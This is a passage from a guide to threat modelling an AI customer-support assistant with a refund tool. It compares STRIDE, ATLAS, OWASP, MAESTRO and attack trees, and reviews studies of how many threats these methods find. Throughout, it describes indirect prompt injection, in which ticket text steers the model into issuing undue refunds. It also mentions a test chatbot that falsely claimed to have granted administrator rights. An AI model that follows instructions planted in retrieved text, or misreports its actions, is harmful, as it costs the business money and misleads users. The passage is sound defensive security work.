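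| Category | Property violated | Example on the path from ticket to refund |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone emails a ticket in another customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone without permission alters tickets in the store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies writing the ticket behind a refund, and the log cannot settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A retrieved ticket contains another customer's address |
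| Denial of service | Availability | Someone files so many tickets that searches return little else |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Text in a ticket causes a refund that its author had no right to order |

One of the two ways Shostack's book describes to apply the STRIDE list is to work by element, checking each type of element only for the categories that suit it. The team checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, because someone can impersonate them and they can deny what they did. It checks data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and also checks stores that hold logs for repudiation. It checks processes for all six categories. The support assistant has 3 outside parties, 7 processes, 4 stores (one of which holds logs) and 20 flows, which makes 121 combinations of element and category (6 + 42 + 13 + 60). The path from ticket to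 refund accounts for 52 of them.

When working by interaction, the team considers the sender, the flow and the receiver together. For flow 7, it asks what could go wrong when the store sends passages to the chat application. That wording makes the team more likely to ask whether the application can distinguish a help article from a ticket.

Software can automate much of threat identification. *Vulnerabilities of the Open Platform Communication Unified Architecture Protocol*, a study of a protocol for industrial machines, used Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on a data flow diagram, obtained 88 threats and summarised the main 30. The tool examines every box on the diagram, but someone still has to read the resulting list and remove the entries that make no sense for the system.

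STRIDE's main weakness here is that it identifies no threat from a malicious ticket until near the end of the data flow. Flow 3 involves no spoofing because the customer uses his own name, and flow 4 involves no tampering because nobody alters the ticket. The threat appears as elevation of privilege only when the refund tool acts on a request that the customer had no right to make. Even then, the application gains no new permissions. It is a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions. A team used to ordinary software might write "elevation of privilege" next to the refund tool, think of stolen passwords, and never connect the entry with the ticket form.

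Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI adapts STRIDE to machine learning. It starts from assets and uses failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure from engineering. The people responsible for each asset list its functions. The team then notes which functions depend on other assets and identifies failure modes, the defects that could impair each function, along with their causes and effects. Finally, security analysts map each failure mode to STRIDE threats. The method includes questions to guide the analysis, including what an asset must *not* do and what has gone wrong with it in the past. The first question works well on the ticket store, which should supply examples of how staff solved similar problems but must not supply instructions to the model.

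They also redefine the six properties for machine learning. Their definition of confidentiality for training data is the most exact. Let *f* be a training set and *F* the model trained on it. Then *f* is confidential if someone observing *F* can infer the same about any entry *e* as they could from observing *F′*, a model trained on *f* with *e* replaced by a random entry. A model that answers by looking up the nearest training example does not meet this definition, because the training set is part of the model.

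The definitions of integrity and authorisation suit the support assistant less well. Integrity means that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information the model uses, and authorisation means only authorised parties can present inputs to it. Customers are authorised to file tickets, so a malicious ticket need not violate either property. Mauri and Damiani's worked example was a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants, where the main worry was that outsiders might corrupt sensor data. Many of the assets they list, such as labelled data and learning algorithms, belong to the company that provides the retailer's model.

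Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, gave the same name to a different adaptation. They assign each category a specific meaning for AI:

- Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a trusted model.
- Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models.
- Repudiation becomes the loss of records that would trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model.
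- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety training.

These new meanings help a security engineer who has never heard of model inversion, but they are narrower than the originals. The retailer's most likely disclosure is an ordinary one, in which the record tool fetches the wrong customer's record and the model repeats it. A team that used only the new meanings could miss this, so it is better to add them to the old ones.

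### Working from catalogues of known attacks

The team can use a catalogue of known attacks instead of working them out again. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, maintains two such catalogues. ATT&CK covers attacks on conventional systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for doing something at a given stage, and a technique as how the attacker does it. ATLAS also has sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies.

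To use ATLAS, the team goes through the techniques under each tactic, checks whether the system has what they require, and records a reason for keeping or dropping each one. For the path from ticket to refund, the team would keep prompt injection and probably drop techniques that require a copy of the model's weights, since the retailer has no copy to steal.

ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. Vectra AI counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, and that a partnership with industry has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded the coverage of agents. An engagement can easily begin under one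 release and end under another, so the team should record the release number next to each technique.

Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has also graded techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic or research setting, and "demonstrated" is a separate grade. Filtering by grade on the website shortens the list, but a technique may have little evidence behind it only because no one has yet tried it on a suitable target, such as a system with a refund tool.

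A team can also use the catalogue to compare attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight. The Center mapped patterns of behaviour to ATLAS, drew the attack flow and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks.

OWASP's Top 10 lists are much shorter. The current list for language-model applications is dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media gives its categories in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, vector and embedding weaknesses, and careless handling of the model's output. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents and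 has more mappings to other frameworks, including ATLAS, so a team can go from a category to specific techniques.

Excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. The refund tool has too many permissions because it can refund any order, and it has too much autonomy if nobody approves its payments. Unbounded consumption, in which an application lets people use the model without limit, rose from tenth to sixth.

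OWASP also has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and released its 2026 edition in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Several of its categories apply to the support assistant. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and human-agent trust exploitation. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also lists tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. The category for insecure communication between agents doesn't apply, because the retailer has only one agent.

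A Top 10 category is too broad to count as a threat. "Prompt injection" doesn't specify who writes the text, where it enters or what happens next. The categories also overlap. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, excessive agency is a weakness in the design, and information disclosure is a result. One malicious ticket can therefore fall under three or four headings, and a team that counts headings will count it as three or four threats.

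Catalogues also contain only what their contributors know about. No catalogue lists the retailer's delivery notes, which customers write and the model reads, as an attack route. The team found that route by tracing flows 13 and 14.

### Working by layer

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a threat-modelling method for agents, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The original version divides a system into seven layers, which IriusRisk, a threat-modelling software vendor, lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation and observability. The security and compliance layer spans the other six. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that arise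 between layers.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, includes a worked example about an assistant that books flights. At first the assistant only retrieves data. A more capable version can also use outside vendors' APIs, the company's approval process and travel standards, employees' profiles and a database of preferred vendors. Bishop Fox applies MAESTRO's seven layers to this version. For the foundation model layer, it lists the threat that computing resources fall short of users' demand, then gives a scenario in which this happens. At the data layer, a team following the same procedure might ask who can edit the database of preferred vendors.

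For the support assistant, one threat at the foundation model layer is that the provider replaces the model with one that follows injected instructions more readily. At the data operations layer, tickets may contain misleading content, and at the agent framework layer, the application may pass on a refund request without checking it. For deployment infrastructure, the team would ask what else on the network can reach the refund tool. For evaluation and observability, they would ask whether anyone would notice an unusual number of refunds. A team drawing only a data flow diagram might not think of that last question, because no arrow represents a person looking at a report.

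The serious threat comes from the combination of these entries, each of which looks tolerable by itself. Any shop gets strange text in its tickets, and the application is meant to pass requests to a tool. A team that runs out of time before examining how the layers interact will therefore have a long list that omits the most important attack. The method still requires a description of how data moves. When the Cloud Security Alliance applied MAESTRO to Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to send each other tasks, it first set out the sequence of messages and the task number that links them.

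Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO's seven layers to a network-monitoring agent and built a working prototype to do so. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, complain that developers deploy agents while threat models lag behind, and propose adding MAESTRO to the automated pipeline developers use to release software.

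IriusRisk claims that STRIDE and other older methods miss data poisoning and model extraction. The original STRIDE does, but Mauri and Damiani had included both in their adaptation by 2022. A stronger reason to use MAESTRO is that it covers threats in systems with several agents, such as collusion between them, but the retailer does not need that part.

MAESTRO's layers are changing, so a reference to "layer 5" needs a version number. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, has ten layers in three domains. Some layers apply across the others and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity.

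### Working backwards from harm

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while others are conditions that must all hold. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999.

For the support assistant, the goal *G* at the top might be "the retailer pays a refund it does not owe". An attacker could put text into a chat message (*C*), a ticket (*T*) or a delivery note (*D*). For any of these to work, the model must request the refund after reading the text (*M*). The attacker could also avoid the model and send a forged request (*F*) straight to the refund tool. In every case, the tool must pay without checking that a refund is due (*E*). In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

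*G* = *E* ∧ ((*M* ∧ (*C* ∨ *T* ∨ *D*)) ∨ *F*)

The formula shows that *E* is a chokepoint. If the refund tool checked each order against the record of returned goods, all four routes would fail, even if the model followed every malicious instruction it read. An attacker would then need to falsify that record, a step the tree does not yet include.

The team can also cut branches that existing controls rule out. Mauri and Damiani drew a tree for tampering with the solar company's training data. They removed the branch in which an attacker adds false sensor readings, because the devices that collect the readings sign them. They kept the branch in which an attacker changes the labels, because the company adds those later and the signatures do not cover them. An attack tree covers only threats related to its top line. The earlier tree starts from money, so it will never lead to a threat against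 customers' records. The team therefore needs at least one tree for each important asset.

Microsoft's red team also starts with the damage. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, drew on more than 80 operations up to October 2024 to build an ontology, meaning a fixed set of parts for describing any attack or failure:

- The *system* is the model or application under test.
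- The *actor* is the person whom the red team imitates.
- The *tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the methods used in them and the steps needed to repeat it, which the team maps to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can.
- The *weakness* is what makes the attack possible.
- The *impact* is the damage that follows.

Although impact comes last in the description, the team starts with it. They ask what the system can do and where people use it, list the possible impacts, and then trace the paths that could lead to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques. Where people use the system matters because the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, which carries much more risk.

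A model's abilities also determine which attack paths are worth testing. Larger models can often read encoded instructions that smaller models cannot, so testing a small model with them would probably waste time. A larger model may also be better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

The ontology can include ordinary software flaws. In one of the paper's cases, an application that processed video with a generative model used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach the system's internal resources. A team that consulted only catalogues of AI threats would have had little reason to check the video library.

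### Harms without an attacker

The actor in Microsoft's ontology may be an ordinary user who means no harm. In one case, the red team imitated people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, it asked an image generator for images of people in various jobs without mentioning their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for bias.

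The support assistant could harm an honest customer in the same way. Suppose she writes that her new heater smells of burning and asks whether she can keep using it, and the assistant says yes. The actor is the customer, and there is no attack technique because she only asks a question. The weakness is that nothing makes the application pass safety complaints to a person, and the impact may be a fire.

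The refund path can also fail without an attacker or any wrongdoing by staff. A member of staff once refunded an order in full as a gesture of goodwill and said so in the ticket. Months later, the application retrieves that ticket for another customer, and the model treats the exception as the retailer's policy. The refund then goes out by the same route as in the attack.

Practitioners disagree about whether harms that involve no attacker belong in a security threat model. *Red Team Vocabulary*, a chapter of an online book, defines a threat model as written answers to four questions, starting with who the attacker is. One practical reason to require an attacker is that the attacker's goals and access limit what the team needs to consider, whereas almost anything can go wrong by accident. If the threat model includes every bad answer a chatbot might give, the team may overlook the few entries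 about stolen money.

Bullwinkel and colleagues want these harms included, but they also give some of the best arguments for treating them separately. They say that security flaws are usually reproducible and their severity is straightforward to assess, while harmful content is subjective and can't be judged without a detailed policy. Judging some of it also requires experts in medicine or psychology. Their own form fits these cases awkwardly. For the distressed user, the tactics include "defense evasion", which describes what the tester was doing but not what a person in distress would do.

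They point out that most AI safety research assumes an adversary and overlooks systems that fail by accident. If a chatbot produces the same harmful content for a malicious user and an innocent one, they think the innocent user's case is probably worse. Published risk lists have also moved toward covering accidental failures. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP's 2025 guide to red teaming counts bias and toxicity among the key risks. OWASP's 2026 list includes misinformation, which can come from a model's own errors and which OWASP describes as one of the leading risks by number of incidents. A team that considered only attackers would miss this common problem.

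The measurement problem affects how the team tests a harm more than whether the team writes it down. A refund tool that checked for returned goods would stop both the goodwill refund and the malicious ticket. It therefore makes sense to keep one list, mark which entries have no malicious actor, and give those entries to people who can judge them. If the contract covers only security, the team can hand these entries to the owner untested.

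### Combining diagrams with catalogues

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* has a two-page chapter called "Threat Modeling for Generative AI/LLM Systems" (OWASP, 2025, version of 23 January, pp. 20–21). It comes after the risks that red teaming addresses and before the strategy, which suits a team that needs to turn general risks into a plan. The chapter is too short to give a full procedure, so a team will need another method for the details. OWASP's AI Exchange adds only that identifying threats includes exploring the attack surface and considering who might attack. A separate OWASP document on agents covers the subject at greater length, with a reference architecture, a threat model, a navigator for its list of threats and several worked examples.

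Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz combine several methods in four steps. The team maps the data flows and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", applies the adapted STRIDE categories at each boundary, builds attack trees, and selects mitigations by risk score. Their web tool also matches the type of model with entries in ATLAS and the OWASP list.

They tested the method on a chatbot that, much like the support assistant, answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. Using the method, they identified the emails as an entry point and indirect prompt injection as a likely threat. They then ran 50 malicious prompts three times each and reported that the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they cleaned the retrieved text and marked it off from the instructions. The drop is evidence for those two defences in one sandbox. It is little evidence for the threat-modelling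 method, because a team working only from OWASP's list, where prompt injection comes first, would also have tested for it.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) automates more of the process. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, and it uses image-reading models and a reasoning model to find threats directly from a diagram of the system. If the diagram leaves out the nightly copy of tickets, the software can't examine that data flow, though a person who knows the retailer's business might still ask where the old tickets come from.

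### Four methods on one path

The table compares what each method produces on the path from ticket to refund. The last column assumes the team drew only the tree for undue refunds.

| Threat | STRIDE on the diagram | ATLAS and OWASP lists | MAESTRO's layers | Backwards from an undue refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a ticket leads the model to request a refund | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection, excessive agency, agent goal hijack | Between data operations and agent framework | Yes |
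| Someone sends a forged request straight to the refund tool | Spoofing | Better covered by ATT&CK | Deployment infrastructure | Yes |
| Someone emails a ticket in another customer's name | Spoofing | Identity and privilege abuse, loosely | Security and compliance | Only if it helps to obtain a refund |
| A retrieved ticket reveals another customer's details | Information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure | Data operations | No |
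| A mass of tickets crowds out the help articles | Denial of service | Unbounded consumption, loosely | Data operations | No |
| The log cannot show which ticket led to a refund | Repudiation | No close match | Evaluation and observability | No |
| A malicious update to the ticketing software alters tickets | Tampering | Supply chain risks | Deployment infrastructure | Only if the tree extends that far |
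| The model treats an old goodwill refund as policy | No | Misinformation, loosely | Easy to miss | Yes, if the tree allows for honest customers |

STRIDE gives the widest spread of threats but has no category for the goodwill refund. The tree finds fewer threats, all of them about the money. The catalogues and layers would be more useful for a system with several agents or a model trained in-house. This comparison is a paper exercise on one path by someone who already knew the answers, so it cannot show how many threats a working team would find with each method.

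If time is short, the retailer's team could begin with a tree for each of its main assets, because the trees show early which parts of the system matter. It could then apply STRIDE to the flows on those branches and use the catalogues last, to check for anything it has missed. Starting with a catalogue tends to fill the list with famous attacks, and people then find it hard to think of others.

### The threat register

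The threat register is the artefact that comes out of this phase. It has one entry for each threat, whichever method produced it. These are two of the retailer's entries:

| Field | T-01 | T-08 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A customer writes a ticket that leads the model to request a refund the retailer does not owe | The model treats an old goodwill refund as policy and refunds another customer |
| Location | Flows 3, 4, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 16 | The same flows |
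| Asset | The retailer's money | The retailer's money |
| Actor and access | Anyone who can file a ticket | No malicious actor; an honest customer asks for a refund |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS AML.T0051, with the release number) | None |
| Weakness | The model reads tickets and instructions as one text; the tool may refund any order | The store does not separate policy from exceptions; the tool may refund any order |
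| Impact | Repeated undue payments until somebody notices | Small undue payments; unequal treatment of customers |
| Existing controls | Neither filter checks tickets | Neither filter checks tickets |
| Assumptions | The nightly copy leaves the text of tickets unchanged | Staff record goodwill refunds in tickets |
| Found by | Attack tree, STRIDE, OWASP list | Attack tree |
| Status | Open | Open |

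The location field lets the team trace a threat back to the diagram and find every entry that depends on a flow if that flow changes. The register also needs fields for priority and test numbers, which the team fills in later.

The impact field should describe what happens to the asset, which may differ from what the model claims to have done. In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's sandbox, the chatbot answered a malicious email by saying it had granted someone administrator rights, but their paper doesn't describe any tool that would have let it do so. If the support assistant announces a refund but no money moves, the impact is a confused customer, which belongs in a separate entry from T-01.

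Different methods often produce the same threat under different names. The team should merge these entries and keep all the catalogue references, so a reader who searches for "excessive agency" still finds T-01. Rejected entries stay in the register with the reason, the date and the name of the person who decided. If the retailer later gives the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses, somebody will need to know which threats the team dismissed because no such tool existed.

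## How many threats the methods find and miss

Some of the threats in a register may not be real, and some real threats may be missing from it. Researchers measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are on the list. If *TP* is the number of real threats on the list, *FP* the number of false ones and *FN* the number of real threats the team missed, then:

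precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Suppose the retailer's team lists 30 threats to the support assistant and 24 of them are real. The team's precision is 0.8. If the assistant faces 60 real threats in all, the team's recall is 0.4.

An expert can estimate precision by reading the 30 entries. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires knowing the total number of real threats, here 60. Researchers instead use a reference list, usually from experts. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts may disagree, work at different levels of detail or miss threats. If a team finds a real threat that the experts overlooked, it gets no credit for recall, and a strict marker may count the threat as false. A team that misses the same threats as the experts will still get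 a high score. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a research plan for a threat-modelling tool, states that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

### People using STRIDE on ordinary software

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well STRIDE worked for 57 master's students. Microsoft had not published any such figures until then. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, and they worked from a published catalogue of threats arranged as trees.

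Two experts made the reference list by choosing the entries in the same catalogue that applied to the system. They counted an entry as missed if a team gave no example of it. On average, a team found 21 real threats, listed 5 false ones and missed 39. The students therefore missed most of the list, even though they could look up its entries in the catalogue. Threats outside the catalogue did not count as missed, so the teams probably found an even smaller share of all the threats to the system.

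Results also varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of its 55 applicable threats, while the median team found about a quarter. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Scandariato and colleagues saw no threat that everyone forgot, and suspected that the number of entries had overwhelmed the students. Denial of service had the most missed threats. False entries were most common under repudiation, where students often wrote scenarios too vague to check. The students were largely unaware of how much they had missed.

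In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and both precision and recall were slightly lower.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) divided 110 master's students into 27 teams, which worked through a diagram of a home-monitoring system either element by element or interaction by interaction. Each team drew its own diagram, so each diagram needed its own reference list. Working by element gave higher recall, a statistically significant difference, and about the same precision.

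Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students, who mostly worked in pairs and had about two hours instead of four. They found no significant difference in precision and did not measure recall, so only one experiment still supports the advantage of working by element. Part of the low precision came from teams that filled in threat categories without describing any threat. One pair submitted 70 entries, of which 7 were correct.

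| Study | Participants and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 41 students, by element | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 16 students, by element | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 14 teams, by element | about 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 13 teams, by interaction | about 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 12 teams, by element | 0.40 | Not measured |
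| Mbaka and Tuma | 10 teams, by interaction | 0.43 | Not measured |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different versions of STRIDE and different rules for what counts as correct. In the 2018 experiment, for example, a threat had to have the right location, category and attacker to count, and the researchers discarded duplicates, which made up about 30% of what the teams reported.

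There is less evidence about professionals. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE by element with eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team analyses assets first and concentrates on the critical parts of the system. The study involved 15 people at two automotive organisations, and two teams in each organisation analysed the same system. Teams using either method found the same number of threats in the time available, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. Four teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result favours starting with the main assets, as the retailer's team would if it drew its attack trees first.

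### What carries over to AI systems

The systems in the student experiments contained no language model, so the percentages should not be applied to systems that do. A red team of professionals who can question the system's engineers ought to do better than students working from a document. But the students had a stable catalogue that covered their kind of system well, and a team testing an AI system has no equivalent.

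The size of the task is comparable, however, because the support assistant's diagram has 34 elements, which puts it between the small and large diagrams in the first study. If long checklists overwhelmed the students, 121 combinations of element and category could overwhelm the retailer's team too.

In the 2018 experiment, student teams were more likely to be right about data flows that crossed a trust boundary, and more likely to list false threats against processes and data stores. They mostly found the best-known threats, such as phishing and stolen passwords. A team with the same habits could easily overlook a malicious ticket in the support assistant's store, because flows 4 and 7 don't cross a trust boundary.

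### Methods made for AI systems

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, tested their tool, ThreatFinderAI, on people as well as on paper. The user draws the system with symbols for AI assets such as models and training data. The tool then looks up threats to those assets in catalogues that include ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange, and the user decides which ones apply.

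Four experts had already written a threat model of a healthcare platform that listed 44 threats. Seven people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then used the tool to try to recreate it. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Three of those four had a background in data science or software, and the other was a pharmacist.

In this experiment, von der Assen and colleagues measured only loosely whether people found threats. They calculated neither precision nor recall, and they acknowledge that the experts' list may be incomplete. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. Someone who drew every asset and accepted every suggestion would therefore find every threat the experts listed, but more than half the threats they reported would not be on the experts' list. The researchers say that users still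 have to discard less relevant threats, and a precision score would have measured how well they did this.

The rest of the evaluation consists of opinions and a case study. On a standard usability questionnaire, the seven participants gave scores from 45 to 85 out of 100, with an average of 62. A law firm then used the tool on a planned system for drafting letters. The tool identified three key threats to customer data, but there was no reference list of threats to check them against.

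*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes another method that starts from assets. The team works out what an attacker could do to each asset, and software matches the answers with a knowledge base of attacks. As with any catalogue, high recall against the knowledge base would be weak evidence that the method finds threats specific to one business.

There is even less evidence for other AI-specific methods. Von der Assen and colleagues note that Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI was not tested with users, and the sandbox test of the other STRIDE-AI did not measure how many threats the method missed.

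### Threat models generated by language models

Adamov and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable applications instead of experts' reference lists. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a banking application, had 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. They gave the same diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5 and catalogues of conventional and AI threats. They gave neither tool the list of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

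| System and tool | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|
| AzureGoat, Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| AzureGoat, ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| VulnBank, Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with the diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with some project documents | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA with more documents | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank, ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 (92%) |

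The Microsoft tool missed all 10 flaws in AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all of them. This is the most relevant result so far for a system like the support assistant, and a good reason not to rely on a conventional STRIDE tool alone.

The score measures only recall. The researchers treated generated threats that matched no known vulnerability as valid, so a tool could raise its score by listing more threats. They also built one of the two tools. GPT-5 might have seen material about these public applications in training. The researchers renamed both to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design.

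The merged result also shows that the overlap between two lists can understate how much both missed. If merging simply combined the two lists, which covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, they had 48 in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common. Here the estimate is 58.5 (54 × 52 / 48), which suggests that the two runs together found almost everything, but they missed five vulnerabilities. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and two runs of one model on the same diagram are not. If two members of the retailer's team produce similar lists, they may just have the same blind spots.

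Other experiments tested narrower skills. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2, Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision and lower recall than the other two, but these scores measure only how well the models categorised threats they were given. The experiment did not test whether they could find threats themselves. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models, some adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity, in 52 configurations on similar material. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling.

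*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) came closer to the real task. It tested o1, o3 and Sonnet, alone or in pairs, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats that were missing from the reference data, which is direct evidence that such lists are incomplete. Their output still lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

Many evaluations measure something easier than correctness. In *Auspex* (2025), experts corrected the categories a tool had assigned to threats and mostly agreed that the tool improved the experience of threat modelling. *AegisShield* (2025) compared generated threats with experts' threats by readability and similarity of wording. Two descriptions with almost identical wording can place a threat in different parts of the system, which matters a great deal when writing a test.

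*ThreatForest* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate attack trees and a panel of language models to score them. An independent judge from another model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of judgements. The scores therefore look stable, but the paper warns that language models that generate threats and those that judge them can share blind spots, and that models may invent threats or attack steps that don't apply. As a defence, its software rejects output that mentions components the system does not have, and a human expert reviews the threats. The software check would catch an attack on a mail server the retailer doesn't own, but not a false claim that the refund tool accepts orders from other shops.

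Experts don't always agree on what makes a good threat model either. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (2026) calls a generated threat model that begins with assets at risk and likely attackers a bad one, although other practitioners would begin similarly. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, 2025) suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a mitigation, explains why the threat matters and fits the system at hand. The retailer's team could quickly check for fit by rejecting any generated threat that doesn't name a flow in the team's own table.

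Some of these results are already dated, since newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 72% accuracy describes models available in early 2025, and current ones may do better. Repeating the VulnBank experiment with a newer model would not tell us much, because the best GPT-5 result missed only five vulnerabilities. A better test would use harder systems and count false positives. In the meantime, a language model is an easy way to get extra candidate threats for the register, provided somebody who knows the system checks them.

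### Testing for threats that are not on the list

A threat register lists only some of the threats to a system. If the retailer's team lists 30 threats with the average precision and recall of the 2015 study's first two years, a rough calculation suggests that about 24 are real and the team has missed about 43 others. With the 2018 figures for working by element, about 18 are real and the team has missed only 11. The team has no good way to tell which estimate is closer to its own case.

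The register will also tend to over-represent famous attacks and threats that fit the diagram, so the team can't assume that the missing threats resemble the listed ones. Tests will eventually expose many of the false entries, after some wasted time. But a missing threat doesn't lead to a test, so the team could test every entry in the register, record perfect traceability and still leave the most serious weakness untested.

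For this reason, a test plan needs some time for testers to explore the system without starting from a listed threat. A tester might cancel an order, ask the support assistant for a refund while the cancellation is still going through, and find that the retailer pays twice. A data flow diagram doesn't show timing, so a team working through it could easily miss this.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument for looking beyond the listed threats. On several benchmarks, automated red teaming finds more vulnerabilities than people do, faster and more cheaply, but each benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and contexts count. The paper describes evaluations that were sound within their scope but missed failures among people outside it. It uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written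 for and the population that uses the system. The retailer's team may have pictured customers who write fluent English and know their order number, so exploration should include some customers who don't.

At least one explorer should be someone who did not write the register, because the people who wrote it will tend to look where they have already looked. Explorers need to record what they tried so that others can repeat their findings and see which parts of the system they ignored. A new threat goes into the register with "exploration" in the "found by" field. If several new threats turn up in the same component, the team should model that component again.

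Exploration takes time away from threats the team already knows about, and explorers have their own favourite attacks. None of the experiments above compared engagements with and without exploration, so they don't show how much of the schedule it should take, and the team has to decide that in the test plan.

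## From a list of threats to ranked scenarios

A threat register usually holds more entries than a team has time to test, and the entries are hard to compare. T-01, the ticket that leads the model to request an undue refund, specifies a location and an impact, but not how much money the retailer would lose or how difficult the attack would be. The team adds these details when it turns the threat into a risk scenario, which traces the threat from its place in the system to the damage the owner would suffer. An attack scenario then describes where the testers will try to cause that damage and which techniques they will use.

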